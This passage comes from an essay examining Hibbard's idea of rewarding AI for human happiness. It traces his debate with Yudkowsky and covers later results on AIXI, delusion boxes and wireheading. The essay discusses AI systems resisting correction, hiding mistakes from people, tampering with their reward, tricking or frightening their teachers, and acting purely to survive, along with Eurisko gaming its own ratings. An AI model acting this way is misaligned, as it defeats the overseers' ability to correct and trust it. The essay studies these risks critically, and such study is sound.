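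In the second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant for a hungry agent than a closed one. Agents with this reward spent half their lives opening empty boxes, much as young animals play, and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, found a similar effect in an evolving population. Agents whose rewards depended only on energy lost interest in mating until the researchers added a separate reward for it.

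These experiments pose a problem for Hibbard's rule that human happiness should be the only reward for a machine's behaviour in the world. Long-term happiness arrives late and has many causes, so a machine might learn much faster if it were also rewarded for, say, keeping people talking. But it would then value conversation for its own sake, and might pursue it at the expense of people's happiness, just as some of the simulated agents drank when they should have eaten. Rewarding happiness alone avoids this conflict, but the machine may learn slowly. Singh and colleagues could find the right balance because they ran thousands of simulated lives and measured fitness exactly, which no designer can do with human happiness.

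### Prediction first, reinforcement afterwards

The leading systems of the 2020s are large language models, which developers train in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word or part of a word in a vast amount of text. If the text is "the barometer fell, so they expected a storm" and the model gives "storm" a probability of 0.2, its penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Training changes the model's weights to raise that probability, and at 0.3 the penalty would be about 1.2. As its predictions improve, the model learns grammar, facts, and some of the reasoning that people put into writing.

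In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for good ones. Silver and Sutton (2025) write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the reward at first came mostly from people's judgements of the answers. Developers have increasingly based it on results a computer can check, such as whether a program runs. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* credits reinforcement learning with the newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

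In their simplest form, the two stages change the weights θ in nearly the same way:

Prediction: Δθ = α·∇ log p(text that people wrote)

Reinforcement: Δθ = α·r·∇ log p(text that the model wrote)

In both stages, the change can make a piece of text more likely. In the second stage, the model has to produce the text first, and the reward r determines whether the change makes that text more or less likely, and by how much. Even if prediction is counted as a special case of reinforcement, with a constant reward of 1 for writing what a person wrote, the model never tries anything out in the first stage, and the people whose words it copies have supplied the right answer at every step.

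This sequence partly matches Hibbard's later design, in which a mind learns its simulation model by predicting accurately. In his account, language represents people's models, so he might have expected a machine that learned to predict language to acquire part of those models.

Hibbard expected machines to learn language mainly through rewards from human teachers, but language models learned it from text before anyone rewarded their answers. This weakens one of his reasons for rewarding machines for human happiness, that a machine needs a reward before it can understand a goal stated in words. Developers can now describe a goal to a machine in ordinary language before reinforcement begins.

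Hibbard also kept the processes that predict separate from those that act. In a language model, both stages of training change the same network, so reinforcement can alter its model of the world as well as its behaviour.

The most serious mismatch is that predicting human text produces behaviour before any reinforcement. A model that can predict what a kind doctor or a swindler would write next can write like either. Reinforcement then makes some of this behaviour more common and adds new skills. The machine's apparent motives therefore come partly from the people who wrote the text, and whoever chooses the reward starts with a machine that already has many human habits. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* discusses this later reinforcement as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, meaning the choice of actions for their results. The more reinforcement developers add, the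 thicker that layer becomes, and the closer the machine comes to the kind Hibbard had in mind.

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind, shows how much reinforcement can add. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then produced a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, using a proof checker to test them. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

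### Is reward enough?

David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's game-playing programs, stated the premise in its boldest modern form in *Reward is enough* (2021), written with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They reasoned that different rewards in different environments could lead to abilities as unlike as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. Even a simple goal can require many skills in a complicated world. A machine rewarded only for selling fruit at a market would do better if it could judge ripeness, bargain, and remember which customers pay.

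If reward is sufficient for intelligence, that helps Hibbard, because a reward for human happiness should also be able to produce great intelligence. But Hibbard went further and argued that intelligent behaviour has to come from reinforcement. Language models count against that claim, since they acquired wide-ranging abilities through prediction before any reinforcement. They do not refute the hypothesis that reward is sufficient, because a learner with enough time and a rich enough world might still have acquired the same abilities from rewards alone. Singh's own experiments with food and water show that a poorly chosen reward can make learning much harder.

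Silver and Sutton conceded part of this in 2025. They wrote that the reinforcement learners that mastered games never moved from simulations to open-ended problems, and that human data gave later systems their breadth. But they argued that a machine that learns only from people cannot go far beyond what people know. They expected the next machines to learn mainly from their own experience over months or years, using world models to predict the effects of their actions. This is close to Hibbard's model, which also includes planning and a long-term view.

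Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with Javed, a former student, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Investors take the premise seriously, but their funding is not evidence that it is true.

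### Rewards from human wellbeing

Silver and Sutton's proposal for choosing rewards also resembles Hibbard's. They want rewards to come from the consequences of a machine's actions. An expert who approves a cake recipe is only guessing at the result, whereas a person who eats the cake can report whether it was good. Other possible signals include how tired someone feels after exercise, how much a headache hurts, and measurements such as heart rate or exam results. Their list also includes profit and power, the rewards Hibbard most feared companies and governments would choose.

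Silver and Sutton suggest a reward with two levels. A user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines signals such as sleep, heart rate and steps walked into a single reward, from which the machine learns its behaviour. Meanwhile, the user's reports of satisfaction adjust the network to improve how it combines the signals. If the machine made someone exercise to the point of injury, for example, the person's complaints would change the reward. Silver and Sutton argue that people could even correct a machine whose goal was to make paperclips in this way, before it used up the Earth's resources, though they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

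Unlike Hibbard's machine, this one serves the person who uses it. If a landlord asked it for higher rents and was pleased with the result, the tenants' unhappiness would not affect the reward unless someone had included it. The correction also depends on honest and timely complaints, which a machine could prevent by teaching its user to expect little.

Byrnes, whose model of the brain also has a learning part steered by innate rewards, replied in 2025 with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes agreed that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagreed that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about their welfare. In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from 2025, Byrnes argued that badly specified rewards will become a serious problem again because programmers write reward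 functions in code, not natural language. Silver and Sutton's network would reduce this problem because it could take a goal in the user's own words, but it would have to interpret those words correctly in situations that neither the user nor the programmer foresaw.

Byrnes had earlier used birdsong, in *Reward Is Not Enough*, to show why the obvious reward can be the wrong one. A young bird needs to practise for a long time before it sings well. If its brain rewarded only good singing, a bad singer that improved slowly would get little reward for practising and might give up. The bird needs to want to become a good singer, but genes cannot easily attach a reward to such a complicated thought, just as they cannot easily attach one to the thought of a friend's disappointment. A designer who wants a machine to care about people's long-term happiness faces the same difficulty, because a smile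 or a report of satisfaction is much easier to detect than a life going well.

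## The dispute with Yudkowsky over what reinforcement can explain

Hibbard and Yudkowsky both expected machines far more intelligent than people, but they disagreed about whether rewards could give such machines good goals. The difference between a smile and a life going well was central to their dispute, which ran, with long gaps, from December 2002 to August 2008. They argued by email on public mailing lists in 2002 and 2003. They started again in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's column as an example of how a well-meaning designer could destroy the world. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* is the best-known version of the argument.

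### Planning and reinforcement

In December 2002 Yudkowsky described reward and punishment as makeshift solutions that evolution had produced, in small steps, in animals that could not yet deliberate. A machine that predicts the results of its actions and picks the one that best serves its goals would not need separate systems for pleasure and pain. It would still learn from good and bad results, because they are evidence about which actions work.

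In May 2003 Yudkowsky wrote, "Reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, not the other way around." For example, suppose a lever is equally likely to be a good one, which pays out 80% of the time, or a bad one, which pays out 20% of the time. A planner that wants coins at first expects a payout half the time. If it presses the lever and gets a coin, the probability that the lever is good rises from 0.5 to 0.8 by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The chance of a coin on the next press is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and after a second coin it is about 0.76. The planner comes to favour the lever as a rewarded rat would, although it has only revised a belief.

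Hibbard thought planning came from reinforcement. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he described the brain's history in four steps, based partly on Bownds's textbook. Nerve cells first connected senses to actions. Then animals began to learn their responses, with simple values such as "eating is good". Later they began to simulate events, which helped them learn from delayed rewards. Finally, the simulations grew to include plans and other animals' minds, and social values for teamwork developed alongside them. Hibbard added that a chess master may consider no more alternatives than a beginner does, but the master plans in larger units built up from earlier plans.

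Yudkowsky allowed that both derivations might work. He doubted that planning could emerge from reinforcement, but admitted that he had not tried to find out how it might. Hibbard conceded less, telling Yudkowsky in May 2003 that a Bayesian method for reinforcement learning does not show that reinforcement learning comes from Bayesian reasoning, and that brains evolved learning before reasoning.

Hibbard's and Yudkowsky's claims could both be true, because Hibbard's is about the order in which animals acquired two abilities and Yudkowsky's is about what a reasoning machine can do without a reward system. Yudkowsky's matters more to a designer, because a machine doesn't have to repeat the history of animals. His claim also affects where the machine's goals come from. The planner at the lever already had the goal of getting coins before it pressed the lever, so receiving them only gave it information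 about how the lever worked. If intelligent machines are planners of this kind, someone has to give them their goals by some means other than reward.

Hibbard complained that the Singularity Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them, so a company could interpret them to suit itself. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory behind them was incomplete. He thought a finished version would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the information reaching the machine, and computations the machine could perform. In 2006 he could not think of any positive proposal in his earlier treatise on Friendly AI that he still considered correct.

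### Where altruism comes from

Yudkowsky also argued that human kindness evolved under special conditions. Human ancestors lived in groups, argued about one another's motives, and were imperfect liars. In his account, people therefore evolved sincerely altruistic motives, along with a talent for convincing themselves that selfish acts served those motives. Someone who becomes intelligent or well informed enough to see through the excuses keeps the altruistic motives and becomes a genuine altruist. A machine has no such ancestors, so Yudkowsky thought these motives would not emerge in it from reinforcement alone, though designers might transfer the finished motives to it directly.

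Hibbard agreed that human morality is complex, but he held that it all rests on the emotions that reward human learning, as modified by social life. He thought a machine would develop its own morality in the same way, from its own values. Since a designer chooses those values, the machine would not need to go through human evolution. If its reward was human happiness, it would develop the rest of its morality through its dealings with people.

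This explains where the machine's concern for people would come from, but not where the rest of human morality would. Suppose a man promises his dying brother that he will look after a garden nobody else will ever see. Many people would say he should keep the promise even if breaking it made nobody unhappy. A machine rewarded only for happiness could learn that people think this and predict who would disapprove of a broken promise, but it would have no motive of its own to keep one.

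Robin Lee Powell, another member of the SL4 list, made a similar objection in June 2006. Powell cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would pursue only what makes them happy, and so might leave their brains' pleasure centres switched on. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise someone in that state as satisfied with life, and neither would the machine. He also considered what people say an important part of how they express emotion. But he accepted that a machine might need other motives too, and mentioned gratitude, guilt and shame among the human ones. This was a concession, since two years earlier he had wanted human happiness to be the only reward for a machine's behaviour in the world.

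In 2002 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if people had goals beyond happiness, and Hibbard answered that achieving goals makes people happy. Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if someone turned out not to really want happiness. Hibbard replied, "Getting what I want makes me happy." It often does, but some people work for years towards a promotion and then hate the job. Hibbard could have avoided such cases by defining happiness as getting what one wants, but a smile would then be poor evidence of happiness. When Yudkowsky asked how the design would recover from a philosophical mistake by its programmers, Hibbard said that this was a major problem for any design. He advised people to be slow and careful as machines came close to knowing billions of people intimately.

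### A machine that deletes its reward system

Yudkowsky's most technical objection concerned machines that can rewrite their own programs. He described a reinforcement learner as having two parts. One holds the current goals, which determine what the machine does, and the other, the reward system, changes those goals in response to rewards and punishments. A machine that could modify itself would use its current goals to decide whether to keep the reward system. Because any future change to those goals would make the machine less likely to achieve them, it would delete the reward system, and its goals would stay as they were at that moment.

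Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 each day its owner enjoys a drink, and has learned the goal of making tea. It considers the next 60 days and predicts that after 30 days the owner will go off tea and want coffee. If it keeps its reward system, it will switch to coffee at once.

| Choice | Cups of tea made | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward system | 30 | 60 |
| Delete the reward system | 60 | 30 at most |

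Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if the machine judges its future by its present goals, in which case it compares the cups of tea and deletes the system. If it compares the rewards it expects instead, it keeps the system.

Hibbard at first thought that Yudkowsky had overlooked the simulation model. Yudkowsky replied that he had included one and could not see how it changed anything. Yudkowsky was right, because both machines in the example predict the same future and differ only in how they score it. Hibbard's better answer was that the system would predict how each change affected its values, meaning its rewards, and would avoid changes that harmed them. In his view, this locked the machine into serving human happiness.

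Hibbard also said that reinforcement is too fundamental to be an optional part of a brain, since a brain that cannot perfectly predict the world has to keep learning. But the tea-making machine could keep learning where to buy tea and how long to brew it without ever learning to want anything else.

Ben Goertzel had raised the opposite worry, that a machine's values would drift as it changed itself. Hibbard admitted that nobody could prove they wouldn't. He suggested asking any sane mother whether she would alter her brain so that she no longer loved her children. She would refuse, but her refusal supports Yudkowsky's assumption, because she judges the operation by the love she has now, even though she might be content afterward and have fewer worries. A machine like her would have stable values, but it would resist correction just as firmly, so its stability is reassuring only if its values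 were right to begin with.

### From mannequins to smiling faces

Hibbard's draft regulation of May 2003 defined human happiness by a program that experts on human behaviour would train to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. In a reply that Hibbard quoted and answered, Yudkowsky wrote that a euphoric drug would satisfy this definition, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work well until it was able to replace people with mannequins, so nobody would see the danger in time.

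Hibbard answered that a system that simply reacts to whatever triggers its reward has nothing to do with intelligence, and that an intelligent machine would build on its simple values as a baby does with its mother. He added that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any value defined by something a machine can detect, and that designers could interpret values without such definitions however they liked. He was right that the argument applies that broadly, but it therefore applies to his own proposal too.

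In his 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiling faces. He asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligent machine rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the kind of neural network Yudkowsky discussed, and that he had since replaced the idea Yudkowsky was criticising. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, programs would recognise human expressions better than people do.

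Yudkowsky replied that the problem applied to learning from labelled examples in general, whatever the type or size of the network. He also thought Hibbard was imagining a machine that reads its program, sees what the programmers meant and corrects their mistake. He objected that a machine has no self apart from its program that could do this, writing that "The AI is the code". In his account, a young machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they do not count. Once it can make them, its teachers' frowns are too few to outweigh the smiley faces.

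In his second complaint, Hibbard argued that Yudkowsky had contradicted himself by imagining a machine that could take over the galaxy but could not tell a smiley face from a person. Hibbard thought a machine that powerful would obviously know the difference, and that any machine that didn't would be too unintelligent to be a threat. He wrote that Yudkowsky had to choose between saying that reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence and saying that it must fail to produce friendliness.

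The dilemma does not work against Hibbard's 2001 design. He had proposed training relatively simple machines to recognise happiness, then building these recognisers permanently into more complex machines. However intelligent the complex machine became, its reward would still come from the simple recogniser. Similarly, a person drinking diet lemonade knows that the sweetener isn't sugar but enjoys it anyway, because knowing this doesn't change how the tongue responds.

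Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any computer can tell a photograph of a tank from a photograph of an empty forest by checking whether the files are identical. To classify them, it also needs to know which differences matter, and the photographs don't contain that information. A superintelligence could therefore see every difference between a person and a smiley face and still classify both as happy.

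Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, took a position between the two in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He argued that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so Hibbard was right that a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident: "It's not that stupid." But Legg agreed with Yudkowsky that rewarding a machine for happy faces was not a very good idea, because even a machine that understood the difference might fill the world with smiling faces if that was its goal.

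### Sixteen pictures

*Magical Categories* contains a well-known story about the danger of learning from examples. The US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then classified the other half perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky had never found an original source for the story and said it might not be true.

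The same thing can happen with much smaller pictures. A two-by-two-pixel black-and-white picture has four pixels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures. Each can be classified as a smile or not a smile, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to classify all 16. Suppose a teacher labels eight of the pictures. Each label rules out half of the classifications still possible, so 2⁸ = 256 remain after eight labels.

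The ninth picture is a smile in 128 of these classifications and not a smile in the other 128. Although the teacher has labelled half of all the pictures, a learner with no preference between classifications has no basis for classifying the other half.

A preference for simple rules helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose the teacher means "the top-left pixel is black", and happens to label only the eight pictures in which the top-left and bottom-right pixels match. The rule "the bottom-right pixel is black" is just as simple and also fits all eight labels, but the two rules give opposite answers for each of the other eight pictures. In the army's case, the top-left pixel corresponds to the tank and the bottom-right pixel to the cloudy sky. More examples of the same kind would not have helped, because the tanks and the clouds always appeared together.

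Things with n yes-or-no properties come in 2ⁿ forms, and LessWrong's *superexponential conceptspace* gives the number of ways to classify them as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Yudkowsky's essay uses the example of a 256-by-256-pixel picture, which has 65,536 pixels. With two possible values per pixel, there are 2^65,536 such pictures, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to classify them. Without an inductive bias, a learner would need a label for every picture. Some online copies of the essay have lost the superscripts and give the number of pictures as 265536.

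Yudkowsky had used a more ordinary example in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an essay from February 2008. If a day can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, warm or cold, humid or not, and windy or not, there are 24 kinds of day and 16,777,216 ways of dividing them into good and bad days for tennis. A learner that considers only rules that either specify or ignore each condition, such as "warm and humid", has 108 rules to choose from, plus one that rejects every day. If each example rules out half of the remaining rules, about seven examples are enough. But the restriction that makes learning this fast also prevents the learner from ever discovering that someone likes to play when it is sunny *or* warm, because no rule it considers has that form.

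The counting is correct, but it doesn't show that a machine will classify things badly. No child sees enough labelled faces to rule out all the strange classifications either, yet people largely agree about what a smile is. So some inductive biases lead to human classifications, and a machine might have or acquire them. Hibbard relied on this agreement in his last email of the exchange, telling Yudkowsky that people know what they mean by "human" and that nobody thinks the word includes a molecular smiley face. He believed that both people and superintelligent machines learn by reinforcement, so he concluded that the machines would classify things within the range of human opinion.

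Learning by reinforcement does not guarantee that a machine will come to agree with people. Dogs also learn by reinforcement, yet they sort the world largely by smell. People agree with one another partly because they have similar brains and needs. A machine that learned from what people write and say might also come to agree with them, but the agreement would come from its training material rather than from reinforcement.

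Yudkowsky also thought that human categories depend on human purposes in ways their users do not notice. Someone sorting paintings would call the *Mona Lisa* a smiling woman, but someone choosing a reward for a superintelligence would not want a painted smile to count. New technology makes this harder by creating cases that nobody had to consider before. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody had needed to answer such a question when labelling them. Hibbard accepted that there would be ambiguous cases and promised agreement only where people already agree, but a very powerful machine would produce many situations in which they do not.

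### Relearning what happiness is

By 2006 Hibbard no longer wanted to build a fixed recogniser of happiness into a machine. In his 2004 symposium paper, he had instead proposed two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The second learns how to act in the world, and is rewarded for human happiness as the first defines it. The recogniser keeps learning, so it can follow changes in people and in what makes them happy.

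Hibbard gave up fixed recognition mainly because people might change. They might be happier in other physical forms, for instance, and a machine would need to keep recognising them as human. He was still not sure that the fixed version would inevitably be dangerous, but he told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column.

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticise this stronger version, in which the machine would recognise people and their emotions as well as any human could and keep relearning how to do so. It would also model each person's long-term happiness and how people affect one another. Yudkowsky compared these improvements to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. He argued that if a fixed recogniser could accept smiley faces as happy people, a relearned one could accept tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing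 with it. In 2008 he imagined the machine making copies of whatever, by its own standards, resembled programmers declaring hydrogen atoms to be happy.

Yudkowsky was too quick to say that nothing relevant had changed. Under the old design, a person who saw the first mannequin and objected could do nothing about the recogniser, whereas under the new one the machine learns from the objection. Whether it learns in time depends on how fast it becomes powerful. Yudkowsky worried about machines that improve themselves so rapidly that nobody can react. In May 2003 Hibbard had expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the point where their intelligence would grow very quickly. Relearning could remove many errors if the machine had decades of small mistakes to learn from, but it might remove none in a few days.

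The new design is also circular, because the machine decides who counts as a person and those people decide whether it is right. Suppose 100 people judge its definition of happiness, and 90 agree with it. If the recogniser stops counting the ten dissenters as people, agreement rises to 100%. The other 90 would probably object to the exclusion, and their objections might reduce the recogniser's reward by more than the exclusion raised it. Hibbard did not specify how to weigh agreement about happiness against agreement about who counts as a person.

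Yudkowsky's argument about self-protection is a problem here too. Suppose the machine counts nervous laughter as happiness and predicts that people would correct this if they noticed. If it judges the future by its current definition, it will count the correction as a loss, because it would produce less laughter afterwards. The processes that act in the world would then have a reason to keep people from noticing. The recogniser might earn more reward by accepting the correction, but it can learn only from what people tell it.

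Richard Loosemore later took Hibbard's side in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He proposed that a machine should check with its programmers whenever its plans might conflict with their intentions. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but had warned that a machine trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why the machine would not consult them first, and accused Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency must override every other aim.

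Loosemore's point is sound if the machine has to ask before it acts, whatever it expects to gain by not asking, but not if approval is just another quantity to maximise, because rewiring is then a way to get more of it. But a requirement to ask first is a rule limiting behaviour, and Hibbard had chosen rewards because he didn't trust rules. To use Loosemore's defence, he would have had to accept that a good reward needs a rule to protect it.

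### Paradigm or algorithm

A disagreement about the term "reinforcement learning" underlay all these exchanges. In June 2006 Yudkowsky said that what he called reinforcement learning was not enough for intelligence. He then predicted that if he named a missing ingredient, Hibbard would say that reinforcement learning already included it.

Hibbard more or less confirmed this. He replied that reinforcement learning is a paradigm, or a formal statement of a problem, and not a particular algorithm. The problem is to find behaviour that brings reward, and any method of solving it counts, including methods nobody has discovered yet. He again counted evolution as an example, and added the scientific method, since successful experiments reinforce theories. In 2003 he had similarly written that many designs "don't look much like reinforcement learning" but at base are learning to satisfy some values.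 He also explained that his early work used "supervised learning" to mean reinforcement by outside trainers, whereas most researchers use the term for learning from labelled examples.

There is a good reason to define the term broadly, since nobody knew in 2006 which algorithms would produce intelligence. Hibbard could reasonably refuse to defend one he had never proposed. If one neural network mistakes clouds for tanks, that doesn't show that every possible learner would. But the broad definition means that almost no failure can count against the theory, because Hibbard can say that any system that turns out to be stupid or dangerous used the wrong algorithm.

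The same breadth makes it hard to predict anything from the theory. If all we know about a machine is that it learns to get reward, we don't know how it will generalise from examples or what goals it will develop. Yet Hibbard confidently predicted that any truly intelligent machine would elaborate simple values into something like a baby's love for its mother, and that it would classify things as people do. These predictions might hold for some algorithms, but they don't follow from the theory.

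Hibbard's own two examples count against his main conclusion. If evolution is a reinforcement learner whose reward is the number of copies of a gene, then that reward shaped people's motives without becoming one of them, since people use contraception. In science, successful predictions reinforce a theory, but a theory has no motives. So choosing the reward can't amount to choosing the motives in every case the paradigm covers. It could for a narrower class of learners, such as machines that predict their future reward and plan to increase it, but Hibbard would then have to defend his proposal for that class and accept whatever its failures showed.

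Hibbard suspected that his paradigm excluded Yudkowsky's own model of intelligence, because Yudkowsky wanted to prove that a machine would never violate certain conditions. Hibbard thought such proofs were hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, whose effective methods include random mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas". If he was right, designers of reinforcement learners would also have to do without proofs of safety. Hibbard accepted this, and said that "more likely" to be friendly was about the best they could achieve.

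Yudkowsky's position was no easier to test. He claimed there was a technical problem with using reinforcement learning "to do pretty much anything", but his examples were about recognising things from labelled pictures, and he said he had no time to explain his own model of intelligence. Hibbard had asked for a general demonstration and did not get one. A critique of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent, might have provided it. Yudkowsky said he would have preferred to criticise AIXI because it was the only proposal exact enough that its author could not escape an objection by appealing to a different algorithm. He left it out of the chapter because introducing it would have taken too much space.

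## What the mathematics of reward maximisers shows

By 2011 other researchers had written the kind of critique that Yudkowsky left out of his chapter. They studied agents modelled on AIXI, which maximise reward by definition and have unlimited time to work out how. Their results helped persuade Hibbard that his proposal contained a serious error, though not the one Yudkowsky had described.

### An agent with no aim except reward

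*Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* introduces AIXI by comparing it to a chess computer. A computer with enough power could play perfectly by working through every possible sequence of moves. AIXI similarly works through every possible course of action, in every way the universe might be.

At each step, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far. Each program q is a guess about the world. A program that is |q| bits long has a weight of 2^(−|q|), which favours simple guesses. A plan π specifies what to do after every possible course of events. AIXI follows the plan that maximises

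Σ_q 2^(−|q|) · R(q, π)

where R(q, π) is the total reward the plan would collect from now on if q were the real world. The version in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) also discounts later rewards by a factor γ.

Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's observations, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. The left lever brings a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct and nothing if the longer one is. The right lever brings 0.5 in either case. AIXI expects about 0.89 from the left lever and presses it. If no reward comes, it discards the shorter program and presses the right lever from then on.

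According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent can expect more reward than AIXI on average over all computable worlds, weighted by their simplicity. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent possible by definition. But no computer can run it. Hutter's time-limited version can perform as well as any program up to a chosen length that can prove how well it will do, but for programs of 100 bits it multiplies the computing time by about 10³⁰. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that the weights depend on a choice the designer makes, and that with a bad choice AIXI may never learn to act well in the world it is in.

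AIXI therefore can't serve as a blueprint, but it can be used to test Hibbard's argument. He had answered Yudkowsky's mannequin example by saying that a system that only reacts to whatever triggers its reward has nothing to do with intelligence. But AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's measure, acts only to maximise its reward.

In a passage that appears in both his 2005 book and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter warns that an agent rewarded by human teachers may, if it is clever enough, trick or frighten them into giving it more reward. He thought this would be true of any intelligence superior to people, not only AIXI. If there are no people to manipulate, the agent might break into its own reward mechanism. Hutter expected it to "probably resist" this where the rewards serve its survival, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term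 consequences.

That comparison holds only if the tampering harms the agent. A drug damages the user's health and judgement, but a machine that changes only its reward signal might avoid such damage.

### Agents that can alter their own inputs

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what such a machine would do. They imagined an agent that observes the world through a "delusion box", which runs whatever program the agent gives it. The agent can leave its observations unchanged or program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.

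Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P, since it gets a reward of 1 if the box exists. If it works honestly, it expects at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is about 0.67 if honest work brings 0.5, and about 0.83 if it brings 0.8. The agent may use the box at a lower P, because the calculation compares the highest possible estimate for honest work with the lowest for the box. Ring and Orseau also assumed that the agent had already explored enough to raise P to the level the argument requires.

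They compared four kinds of agent that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it receives | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeker | Quickly observing that it has reached a goal | Shows itself the goal |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its observations | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | What it learns about the world | Does not use it consistently |

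If the goal would take ten steps to reach and three to fake, the goal-seeker will use the box even if it thinks the box has only about a 1 in 128 chance of existing. The predictor's behaviour is a problem for Hibbard's 2004 design, which rewards some processes for predicting accurately. Such a process could improve its score by simplifying its observations instead of understanding them better. The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because it can learn less from a program it wrote itself than from the world. Ring and Orseau thought the knowledge-seeker might be the most suitable design for a general machine intelligence, but an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to care whether people are happy.

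Ring and Orseau then made the agent's own program part of the world, so that events could change it. In a special case, they showed that the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The box guarantees it a reward of 1 for as long as its program stays intact, so only the program's survival still affects its total reward. It has falsified only the reward, so it still receives accurate information about its surroundings and can defend itself competently. This result conflicts with Hibbard's aim of building machines with no interests of their own.

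These results are arguments about idealised agents, and Ring and Orseau gave full proofs only where they could. Whether an agent would falsify its reward depends heavily on what it compares when it chooses. If the tea-making machine in the earlier example judged its future by the cups of tea it would really make, it would have no reason to use a box that falsified its reward. AIXI compares rewards by definition, but we can't tell from the mathematics whether training produces machines that do the same. The agent also has to know that the box exists. Until it does, a reinforcement learner does the work it was built for, and its designers get no warning that it would use the box.

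A program from the late 1970s shows that this can happen in practice. Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko could change its own rules for judging its work. One night it began to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it met this new goal by doing nothing until morning. On another occasion, a rule earned a very high rating by adding itself to the list of rules that had proposed successful ideas. Lenat solved the problem by putting the code that assigned ratings where Eurisko could not edit it.

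Daniel Dewey reached a similar conclusion in 2011 in *Learning What to Value*, without using a delusion box. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) summarises Dewey as arguing that reinforcement learners will alter their surroundings to get rewards whether or not this achieves their designers' goals. Dewey assumed that such an agent's real goal is the reward, which is only a proxy for what people want. The two conflict as soon as some arrangement of the world brings more reward than serving people does. Dewey proposed agents that start out uncertain about what to value and learn it from evidence that their designers specify.

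But an agent that learns its values from evidence can tamper with the evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how it might shift the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy. For example, a machine that has only tea and isn't sure whether its owner likes tea or coffee might ask a leading question to get the answer "tea".

### The error Hibbard admitted

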